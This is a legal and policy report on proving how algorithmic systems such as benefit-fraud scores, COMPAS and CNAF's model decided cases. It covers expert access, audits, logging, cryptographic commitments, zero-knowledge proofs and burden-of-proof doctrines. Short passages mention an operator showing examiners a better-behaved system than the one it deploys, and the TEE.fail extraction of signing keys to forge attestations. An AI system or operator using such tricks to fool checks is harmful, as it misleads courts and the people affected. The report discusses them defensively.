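A claimant's expert has a strong motive to look for faults and the operator's expert has a motive not to find any, but courts can accept this because each side can question the other's expert. A New York court let Cynthia Rudin examine COMPAS despite her public hostility to the company that makes it. But the process is fair only if both experts can work with the same material. An agency's expert who has run the model for months will easily outmatch a claimant's expert who has seen only a printout. And someone who has just lost part of her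 benefits probably can't pay for an expert at all.

A court can instead appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did in the credit score case. This avoids partisanship, but the judge may simply adopt the expert's conclusions. The European Court of Human Rights considered this danger in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), brought by the parents of a young woman who had died in hospital. A French court had appointed a medical expert to examine whether the hospital was negligent in giving her an anaesthetic. The expert interviewed hospital staff without the parents present and used documents the parents had not seen.

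The parents could criticise the finished report, but the European court did not think this gave them a real chance to influence the outcome. The expert was answering the same question the judges had to decide, in a field the judges did not understand, so the report was likely to dominate their decision. Most judges know no more about neural networks than about anaesthetics, so the claimant's side should see the expert's plan and early results while there is still time to change the tests. In US federal courts, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets each party question a court-appointed expert and call experts of its own.

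Regulators see many systems and may have powers that claimants lack, but their findings vary in strength. For example, a court would want to know whether anyone had run the British benefits model before the Independent Monitoring Authority was told that nationality is not a risk factor. The letters that satisfied the Bulgarian surveillance bureau in *Kanev* are even weaker evidence. If a judge relies on a regulator's findings, the claimant should be able to dispute them.

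### France's commission for secret algorithms

A standing body can examine a system before anyone sues and re-examine it whenever it changes. France has one for its intelligence services, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR). Its nine members are four parliamentarians, four judges and a specialist in electronic communications. Article L. 851-3 of France's internal security code lets the services run automated programs on telecommunications data to detect connections that may reveal a threat. The power originally covered only terrorism, but Parliament later extended it to foreign interference on a trial basis.

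The code gives the commission unusually good access. Before the prime minister authorises a program, the commission gives an opinion on it and on its detection parameters. Once the program is running, the commission has permanent, complete and direct access to it and to the data it collects. The services must also report any change to the program or its parameters. The first authorisation lasts two months, and a renewal request must include the number of identifiers the program flagged and an analysis of whether those flags were relevant, which is close to an error rate. Officials need a separate authorisation to identify the person behind a flagged connection, and the commission must again give an opinion first.

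The commission does well against the list in *Kanev* on obtaining and scrutinising material, but it can't make binding decisions. A 2021 reform partly makes up for this. If the prime minister authorises surveillance against the commission's advice, the matter goes at once to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court has 24 hours to rule, and the surveillance can't begin until it does, except in justified emergencies.

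The public learns much less. The commission's annual reports have disclosed how many algorithms the prime minister has authorised, starting with the first in 2017, but not their parameters. Anyone who suspects the services are watching her can ask the commission to investigate. The commission will tell her that it has made the necessary checks, without confirming or denying surveillance. She can then go to the Conseil d'État, whose specialised judges are allowed to see the secret material. The commission's findings could be excellent evidence for those judges, but she could say little in reply.

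French law also assumes that a program has detection parameters that an authorisation can specify. A large neural network would have none that the commission could read, despite its access. But the commission could test the model every month and compare its flags with what investigators later found, which a court hearing a single case can't easily do. That requires engineers and statisticians on the staff. Britain's surveillance commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel, but the panel's legal role is to advise on how technology affects surveillance powers and privacy, and it does not certify individual systems.

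A similar body for benefit models could be more open than the French commission. It would have to protect claimants' data and perhaps a few indicators that fraudsters could exploit, but it could publish its methods and error rates for claimants to use in court.

### American rules on expert and machine evidence

Before a US federal court admits expert testimony, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to show that it will probably help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested a method and how often it goes wrong. An auditor of the benefits agency's model would have to meet this standard to testify as an expert at a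 federal trial. Hearings within an agency often follow looser rules.

Rule 702 also covers an AI tool that an expert uses to reach a conclusion, but it may not apply when nobody testifies as an expert. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin imagines a police officer telling a court that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

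The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The original draft, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the draft. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* also objects that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data.

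Judging by his article's title, Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements by people the other side cannot question in court. The committee considers the rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with Rule 707 for now, but revised the draft. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering an AI system's output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

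The draft's explanatory note would be useful to judges even if the rule never takes effect. It suggests that they consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
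- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

Rotterdam would have had trouble using its model's score as evidence against a 24-year-old. The model was trained on so few young people that a judge would have had to ask how it could be reliable for her.

Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. When work on the rule began, Judge Sullivan, a member of the committee, remarked that a system no witness can explain may still be reliable but does not fit the traditional *Daubert* analysis, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

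The exception for low error rates makes sense when people can check the output, as they can when a program matches one picture of a face to another. The exception would not help the benefits agency much if it used a score to prove that a claimant broke the rules, because a model like Rotterdam's is wrong about most of the people it flags. The agency would more likely use the score to show that it had grounds to investigate. Even if the model were much more accurate, the court would still have to decide whether those grounds were lawful and whether the selection was discriminatory.

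Rule 707 is unlikely to help anyone soon. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee had planned to consult technology experts about the draft in the autumn. It heard from outside experts on 15 October, but Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes only their discussion of deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

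### What an audit report should contain

Whatever the local rules of evidence, a judge can't assess an audit from its conclusion alone. A usable report on the benefits agency's model would state at least:

1. the criteria, such as the largest acceptable difference between women's and men's rates of wrongful flags, and who chose it
2. the access the auditor received, for example to the weights and investigation results but not to staff emails
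3. every test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing
4. the model's error rates for each relevant group, and the uncertainty in those figures
5. the exact version of the model and the dates of the tests
6. the limits of the work, such as groups with too few people to test

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar standard structure for audits of leading AI companies, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They want auditors to be able to define their own criteria and measures instead of just validating the ones the company chose. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for "audit cards", short standardised records that include the type and level of access an auditor had.

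The full list of tests matters because some can produce significant results by chance. Suppose an expert makes 20 independent comparisons between groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, and the model treats all the groups alike. The chance that at least one comparison looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the claimant's expert reports only that one, the report will mislead the court.

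The agency can exploit chance in the other direction. A study with 80 percent power misses a real difference one time in five. If the agency commissions three independent studies of this kind, there is a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one will find no significant difference, and the agency could submit that one and withhold the others. The judge should therefore ask what other audits exist, although legal privilege may protect some of them, as it did Workday's bias tests. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

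An auditor may also have accepted much of the agency's information without checking it. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. A single benefits model is much easier to examine than an entire AI company, so a court-ordered audit could probably provide more assurance. The audit report should still identify which findings rely on unverified information from the agency.

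Brundage and colleagues add that the company should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before the report is final, without being able to influence the conclusions. In a lawsuit, the claimant needs the same opportunity. She may know, for example, that the agency's records of missed appointments are unreliable, which an auditor working only from those records could easily overlook.

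The terms of a recent outside investigation at OpenAI fell well short of what a court would need. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at the company's offices for six days. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, which the evaluation group METR published in August 2026.

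Such terms may be tolerable for a quick investigation that a company permits voluntarily, and six days inside a company can reveal things outsiders would never find. But a court could not treat the investigators' silence on a question beyond the seven covered as evidence that nothing was wrong. If a judge received a report made on these terms, she could read the redacted passages in private or require the company to show them to the claimant's lawyers under a protective order. She would have to order new tests to learn how the main model behaves.

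## Is the system examined the one that made the decision?

Even if an auditor records exactly which version of a model she tested, it may not be the version that made the decision. Suppose the benefits agency's model gave the claimant her score of 0.83 in March, and her case reaches court eighteen months later, after the agency has retrained the network twice. If an expert changes the claimant's nationality and runs the current version, the result shows how that version treats nationality, but not necessarily how the March version did. Error rates and material that a judge reads in private can also describe the wrong version.

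The system can also change without retraining. The agency may have lowered its cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 because it hired more investigators. A supplier may have updated the program that prepares the data, or withdrawn the old version of a language model that the agency rents over the internet. Officials also keep editing case files. Once the investigator has recorded an undeclared partner, the claimant's file contains an extra adult, so even the original model would now give her a different score.

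An operator could also show an examiner a system that behaves better than the one it deploys. But versions can come to differ without any dishonesty, and a dispute about the wrong version has already reached France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État.

### The French family benefits score

CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households. Every month a program gives each household a score between 0 and 1. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a high score means a high risk that the household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. A list ranked by score helps inspectors choose whom to check. Checks chosen with this list made up less than 1 percent of all CNAF checks in 2024, but nearly half of the on-site checks,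 in which an inspector can visit the home and question the neighbours.

The model is a logistic regression, like the small, readable one at the start of this report, so opacity was never the main difficulty. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code in 2022, and CNAF refused. According to *Application Instituting Proceedings*, by the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2024), the French commission on access to administrative documents then said CNAF could release the versions it no longer used. In March 2023 CNAF handed over parts of two old models, dated 2010 and 2014. It removed some variables from the 2014 model because they might still be in the current one, which it had designed in 2018 and put into use in late 2019.

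In July 2024, La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations asked CNAF to stop scoring people. CNAF didn't reply, which under French law amounted to a refusal on 16 September 2024. The organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal, in case no. 498440. They argue that the scoring is disproportionate and discriminatory, and that it breaks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. They had to rely largely on the two old models to support these claims.

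The claimants' next filing, *Mémoire en réplique* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, December 2025), asked the court to order CNAF to produce the current code and the weight of each variable. They wanted to simulate which households scored highest. France's rights ombudswoman, the Défenseure des droits, had already told the court that it could not expect the claimants to supply details of a model they had no way of seeing.

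### Five days in January

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published on its website the code and coefficients of a new model, with an explanatory note. The new model had replaced the 2018 one that month. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, the defence CNAF filed on 20 January still argued for keeping the current code secret and did not mention the publication. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 model, because CNAF had been using that version when it refused to stop. It had received no answer when the claimants filed their response two days later.

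The new code is a poor substitute for the old. CNAF earlier described the 2018 model as having 41 variables, including any disputes over a household's file and the social and economic profile of its municipality. The new model has two parts, with 17 and 11 variables, and CNAF left out addresses, past disputes and data on how often people contact their local office. An expert who read only the published code could correctly report that it ignores where people live, but this would mislead the court about the model that scored everyone for the previous six years.

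The court has some evidence about both versions. In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians compared the households in the top 5 percent of scores with all recipients, under the old model and the new one. According to the claimants, both models over-represent single parents, particularly women, and households with a member from outside the EU. CNAF has questioned whether its own study is reliable. The claimants reply that it covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error can't explain the result. The claimants' argument seems stronger, but CNAF can still argue that the selection is justified despite the over-representation.

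Which version matters also depends on what the claimants ask for. They mainly ask the court to annul the 2024 refusal. As a fallback, they ask it to end the scoring from 1 January 2026, arguing that the new model is also unlawful, which French judges can assess as things stand on the day they rule. The court might also consider the new model under the main claim, because it said in a 2019 case, *Association des Américains accidentels*, that it reviews a refusal to repeal a regulation under the rules in force when it decides. Someone who contests a 2023 home visit can challenge only the 2018 model, because no other version could have put her on the list.

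CNAF withheld the 2018 model on the legal ground that releasing it could hamper the detection of offences. That ground seems weak now that CNAF has retired the model and anyone can download its successor. La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### What an expert needs to repeat one score

CNAF's note lists an odds ratio for each fact about a household. This ratio multiplies the odds of an overpayment, which are the probability of an overpayment divided by the probability of no overpayment. The ratio for having a child over 19 is 1.5 in the first part of the model and 2.1 in the second. If a household would otherwise score 0.30, having a child over 19 raises its score to 0.39 in the first part and 0.47 in the second.

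The first part covers the months before CNAF began filling in people's income declarations, and the second part covers the months since. The final score weights each part by its share of the past 24 months. CNAF says it will freeze the model for several years, but these weights change every month until March 2027, when the first part drops out.

In most of France the new declarations began in March 2025, so the second part counted for 10 of the 24 months in January 2026 and will count for 22 in January 2027. Suppose a household scores 0.50 on the first part and 0.80 on the second. If CNAF takes a simple average by months, the final score rises from 0.625 to 0.775 over that year, although neither the household nor any coefficient has changed. To reproduce a score, an expert therefore needs to know the month it was calculated for as well as the model.

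To repeat a score and trace what followed from it, the expert needs at least these records:

| Record | What the operator has to keep |
|---|---|
| Model version | The weights, the code that ran them and the date |
| Input record | A copy of the data as the model received them, since officials will edit the file |
| Preprocessing | The rules that turned the file into inputs, such as how the program treated a blank field |
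| Threshold | The cut-off or, for a ranked list, the whole list for that office and month |
| Random seed | The number that started any random step, such as the choice of control cases |
| Human steps | Who saw the result, what else they considered and why they acted |

A frozen regression can calculate a score without a seed, but a language model that writes recommendations usually needs one. Even with the seed, the model may answer slightly differently on other hardware, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions can vary, so the operator should also keep the original answer.

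The last row of the table matters a good deal in France, where inspectors have no national cut-off score. According to figures CNAF gave the court, 63 percent of households with scores above 0.9 had a check within twelve months, compared with 28 percent of those with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The claimants say these figures understate the score's influence because they combine different types of check and don't account for differences between local offices. Inspectors also plan visits around their travel routes and must normally leave a minimum period between score-based checks. An expert could therefore reproduce a household's score exactly without finding out why the inspector visited that household and skipped one with a higher score.

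Storage is a weak reason for not keeping the inputs. At four bytes per value, 28 inputs for 13.8 million households take up about 1.5 gigabytes a month, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a better objection, since the operator would be keeping years of family and income data about people who never complain. The operator could meet much of this objection by restricting access to the copies and deleting them once the time limit for a lawsuit has passed.

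### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. Under Article 11, the developer must write technical documentation before a system goes into service and keep it up to date. Under an annex, this documentation must include the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions and what the developer has changed. Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events in logs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the developer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for the organisation that uses the system.

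An agency could follow these articles and still be unable to reproduce a score. Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the input data behind each match and who verified it. The Act has no such list for benefit scores. Six months is also short for a lawsuit. The French claimants were still asking for the 2018 model sixteen months after the refusal they were challenging.

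The EU has postponed the duties in Articles 11, 12 and 19 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance, unless someone significantly changes the design first. CNAF might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to a logistic regression, since its note seems to distinguish data-mining models like this one from projects that use artificial intelligence.

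Until these duties apply, much depends on national law and on how quickly the judge acts. When a claim arrives, the judge can order the agency to preserve a copy of the model, the claimant's inputs and that month's list. The order costs the agency almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to decide yet who may see the material.

### Sealing a model with a hash

A copy that the agency kept itself is only as trustworthy as the agency. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a remedy from cryptography called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency fixes its model in advance without showing it to anyone, and cannot swap it later without being caught. The calculation is short:

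c = H(r, m)

Here m is the model file, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The agency would use it like this:

1. Before a new version goes live, the agency calculates c and publishes it, perhaps in an official gazette.
2. Each time it scores a claimant, it commits to her inputs and her score in the same way. (It can combine millions of these commitments into one published string.)
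3. If she sues, the agency gives the court's expert the model, her inputs, her score and the random numbers.
4. The expert recalculates the strings. If they match, these are the original files, because changing even one weight would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's string.
5. The expert runs the model on her inputs and checks that it gives 0.83.

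The random number prevents anyone from guessing the record from its hash. A benefits record with a dozen fields has few enough plausible versions that, without the random number, a computer could hash them all and see which one matched.

If CNAF had published such a string for its 2018 model in 2019, it could have kept the model secret for six years and still proved in 2026 that the file it handed over was the right one. It is too late for that now, but if CNAF hands over the model, an expert can run it on old inputs and compare the results with scores stored at the time. Agreement across thousands of households would be strong evidence that the model is the one CNAF used, provided nobody has altered the stored scores.

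Kroll and colleagues also want the agency to commit to its random choices. Otherwise it could redraw its control cases until a particular person came up. To prevent this, the agency commits to a secret number and later combines it with a public one that it could not have predicted, such as the result of a lottery draw.

### Proofs and attested chips

An expert who is allowed to inspect the model can stop at step 5. If the operator won't show the model to an expert, or the claimant doesn't trust the expert, the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets a checker verify that the committed model produced the committed score from the committed inputs, without revealing the model.

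The method treats a model's calculation as a long list of multiplications and additions. Suppose the agency claims that aᵢ × bᵢ = cᵢ for a million different values of i. After the agency has committed to all these numbers, the checker picks random numbers rᵢ and tests a single equation:

sum over all i of rᵢ × (aᵢ × bᵢ − cᵢ) = 0

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number p. The sum is zero if every multiplication is right, but if even one is wrong, the sum is zero only with probability 1/p, and p commonly has 77 digits. Practical systems add steps so that the checker reads only a short proof and never sees the numbers. These systems work with whole numbers, so the agency would have to round its model's weights and use the rounded version for its real decisions too.

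Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, though the amount needed has been falling. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under fifteen minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with more than 100 million weights. The benefits agency's network has about 1.3 million weights, and the agency would have to prove only the scores that people contest, so computing time should not be much of an obstacle.

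The proof shows that this model gave this output for these inputs. A model that added 0.2 to every foreigner's score would pass, and so would a score calculated from a false record of the claimant's missed appointments. Kroll and colleagues note that an operator can also prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. This would help against a suspicion of favouritism, but the rule itself may still be unlawful.

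Attested hardware takes less computing time. A chip calculates a hash of the program and model loaded into a protected part of the machine, then signs the hash with a key built in at the factory. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one the agency published. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical questions to a language model, so an operator could attest every decision, not just the contested ones.

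But the checker has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues read the memory traffic of up-to-date Intel and AMD servers and extracted the signing keys, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with those keys can forge an attestation for a model that never ran. Companies mostly buy this hardware to protect their data from the owner of a rented server, who has little reason to attack a customer. In a lawsuit, the operator may own the server and have a reason to cheat. A court that relies on attestation should therefore ask who has had physical access to the machine.

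## What happens when the operator cannot show that the system is lawful?

A trial can end without establishing whether the system is lawful. The operator may have deleted the model that made the decision, or kept it and found that no test settles the claimant's complaint. The judge still has to rule for one side. The claimant usually bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence leaves the question open. This rule rewards the operator for using a system that chooses people in a way nobody can explain. Courts and legislatures have responded in several ways, some much harder on the operator than others.

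### An unexplained pay gap at Danfoss

One answer comes from a 1980s pay dispute that did not involve machine learning. Danfoss, a Danish company, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees saw only their total pay and did not know which criteria the company had applied to them or how. A union brought a claim for two women, one in the laboratory and one in the warehouse, but lost in 1985 because it had compared too few employees. It then brought figures for 157 employees, which showed that men earned 6.85 percent more than women on average.

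In the ruling usually called *Danfoss*, the European Court of Justice reasoned that women in this position could compare only average pay. Unless averages could shift the burden of proof, the women could not effectively enforce their right to equal pay (*Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia*, 1989, Spanish text). A woman must therefore show that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average. If she does, and the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" (Úřad vlády ČR, *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, English version), the employer must prove that it does not discriminate.

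The judges expected an employer to do this by showing how it had applied each criterion, which would force it to make the system transparent. They said an employer need not specially justify paying for length of service, because experience generally makes people better at their jobs. It can justify paying for training, or for adapting to different hours and workplaces, by showing that these matter for the particular job. But if "flexibility" means the quality of someone's work, and the criterion systematically disadvantages women, the employer must have misused it, because the judges found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

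Suppose the benefits agency's model flags 15 percent of foreign nationals and 10 percent of citizens, as in the earlier postcode example. Under a rule like the one in *Danfoss*, the claimant would need only those two figures, from a large enough group, to shift the burden to the agency. (EU law now has similar rules for other discrimination claims. Its directive on race excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, however, so she might have to show that the gap follows ethnic origin.)

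The agency could not state its model's criteria and defend them one by one, as the judges expected Danfoss to do. Danfoss's managers presumably knew what they had rewarded, but nobody at the agency can say what criteria the model uses. An employer in this position has to prove that it does not discriminate, but describing the criteria is only one way to do that.

### The untested cameras in South Wales

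A claimant needs statistics to use *Danfoss*. Edward Bridges had none that showed bias in the facial recognition software used in South Wales, so he relied on the equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He complained that the police had never found out whether the software discriminated, but did not allege that it did. He won on this point as well as on the vague rules about watchlists.

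A lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in this complaint because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to make an authority look for problems it might otherwise miss.

The police pointed out that officers checked every match. The court replied that people also misidentify faces, and that these checks did not tell the police whether the software was biased. A police constable had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no bias. His figures gave little support to this conclusion, since 66 percent of the alerts about men were false, compared with 82 percent of those about women. The software had repeatedly matched passers-by to two women with unusually generic features, which may explain part of the gap. The larger problem was that the system had deleted the data of everyone who passed without an alert. The constable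 therefore didn't know how many men and women the cameras had scanned, and could not work out how often the software wrongly flagged either group.

A witness from the software's supplier said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the exact composition, which he called commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert replied that nobody could rule out bias without knowing the composition. The Court of Appeal did not decide between them. It accepted that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that the police could not rely on it, because they cannot delegate their equality duty to a company. The police had never checked the software for bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification".

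An operator can comply without obtaining anyone's trade secrets by having the system independently tested. For facial recognition software, a laboratory can run it on thousands of faces of people whose identities are known and count the mistakes for each demographic group. London's police later relied on such tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

The court declared that the police in South Wales had breached their duty and ordered nothing more, because both sides agreed that a declaration was enough. That duty concerns how an authority makes decisions, and it requires only reasonable steps. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how much of the burden of testing an algorithm, and of proving that it discriminates, courts should place on the government and how much on the person affected. The ruling puts the burden of testing on the police, but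 someone who claims that the software discriminated against her would still need some evidence.

### What an official has to ask about a score

English law also has a broader duty to make reasonable inquiries, which extends beyond discrimination. It is named after a 1970s case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out an approved plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The House of Lords ruled against the minister.

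Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Tameside duty of inquiry applies when officials act on advice from AI, so an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much she has to ask depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. Applying the duty this way would fill a gap in British data protection law. Since February 2026, people subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing have had specific rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the decision. They don't have these rights if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result.

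Suppose a manager at the benefits agency sends an investigator to the claimant's home because of her score of 0.83, without asking how often people with high scores have broken a rule. On the earlier reading of Rotterdam's figures, the rate would be about 32 in 100. A manager who knew this might well send a letter first. If a judge found that no reasonable manager would have gone ahead without asking, the judge could quash the decision, and the agency would have to consider the figure and decide again.

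The duty to inquire is hard to breach. As Huq explains, an authority decides for itself how much to inquire, and it does not breach the duty merely because further questions would have been sensible. Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. This seems right for a model that nobody has tested. Craig's doubts have more force where an authority has commissioned a thin validation report, since a court that asks only whether the authority behaved irrationally would probably accept the report.

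### A sentence in Wisconsin and dismissals in Houston

American courts have treated two secret scores very differently. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, the risk program later at issue in *Flores v. Stanford*, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings among his reasons for refusing probation. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed the facts.

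The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* upheld the sentence in 2016. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the answers to 21 questions about his criminal history. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) summarises. Any report containing a score needs a written warning on four points:

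- Northpointe keeps the weighting of the factors secret
- nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- users must keep monitoring and readjusting such tools as populations change

A judge who reads this warning knows the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. She can ignore the score or trust it a little less, but neither response corrects the error. The secrecy also weakened the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the court could not find out who was right. It still concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate.

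Teachers in Houston did better. The city's school district rated them with a program from the software company SAS, which compared the progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher who scored −1.99 was rated "below" average and one who scored −2.01 "well below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to Education Week (2017), this approach put some groups at risk of lower scores, including teachers of pupils who were still learning English.

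SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. Because the program compared teachers with each other, correcting one score could change all the others. The district told teachers that a correction would require it to pay for a new analysis of everyone.

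The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. In *Banks* (1982), an appeals court overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The Houston judge found that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He did not think this entitled them to SAS's trade secrets. If an agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

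The judge had only refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial, which is not a final judgment. The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said the settlement effectively stopped the district from dismissing teachers based on these scores, because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standards.

The courts gave teachers' jobs more protection than a defendant's liberty, which is uncomfortable. The cases differed in that Houston treated a low score as a reason for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin courts regarded Loomis's score as one factor among several. Loomis could also check many of the facts behind his score. But a score still matters to the defendant when a judge cites it as a reason for refusing probation. Courts can also order disclosure to experts under a protective order, as judges later did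 in *Pickett* and, for COMPAS itself, in *Flores*.

The objection that succeeded in Houston might not defeat a score from an opaque model. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had followed its own method, using the right data and software that worked properly. If the benefits agency gives an expert its frozen model and the claimant's data, he can check all of this even if he cannot explain her score. A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed SAS's calculations while keeping its method secret, but it would not have detected a wrong test result in the data.

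The teachers lost their other arguments. They said that the scores bore no rational relation to good teaching, but one of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with good teaching under one definition of it. The judge held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". An opaque score could therefore pass both tests if anyone can recalculate it and it works slightly better than chance.

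### Disclosure and presumptions for faulty products

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with secrecy and complexity separately. It treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not help the benefits claimant recover her payments, because it does not cover lost income on its own. But its rules on evidence would suit other disputes about learned systems.

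Suppose an insulin pump controlled by a learned system gives a patient a dangerous dose, and she sues the manufacturer. The case could go like this:

1. She gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pump's record of the dose and her hospital notes.
2. Under Article 9, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way.
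3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the pump was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but the technology is so complex that she would have excessive difficulty proving her case, the court can still help her. She must show that the pump was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused her injury, and the court must then presume what she cannot fully prove.
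5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

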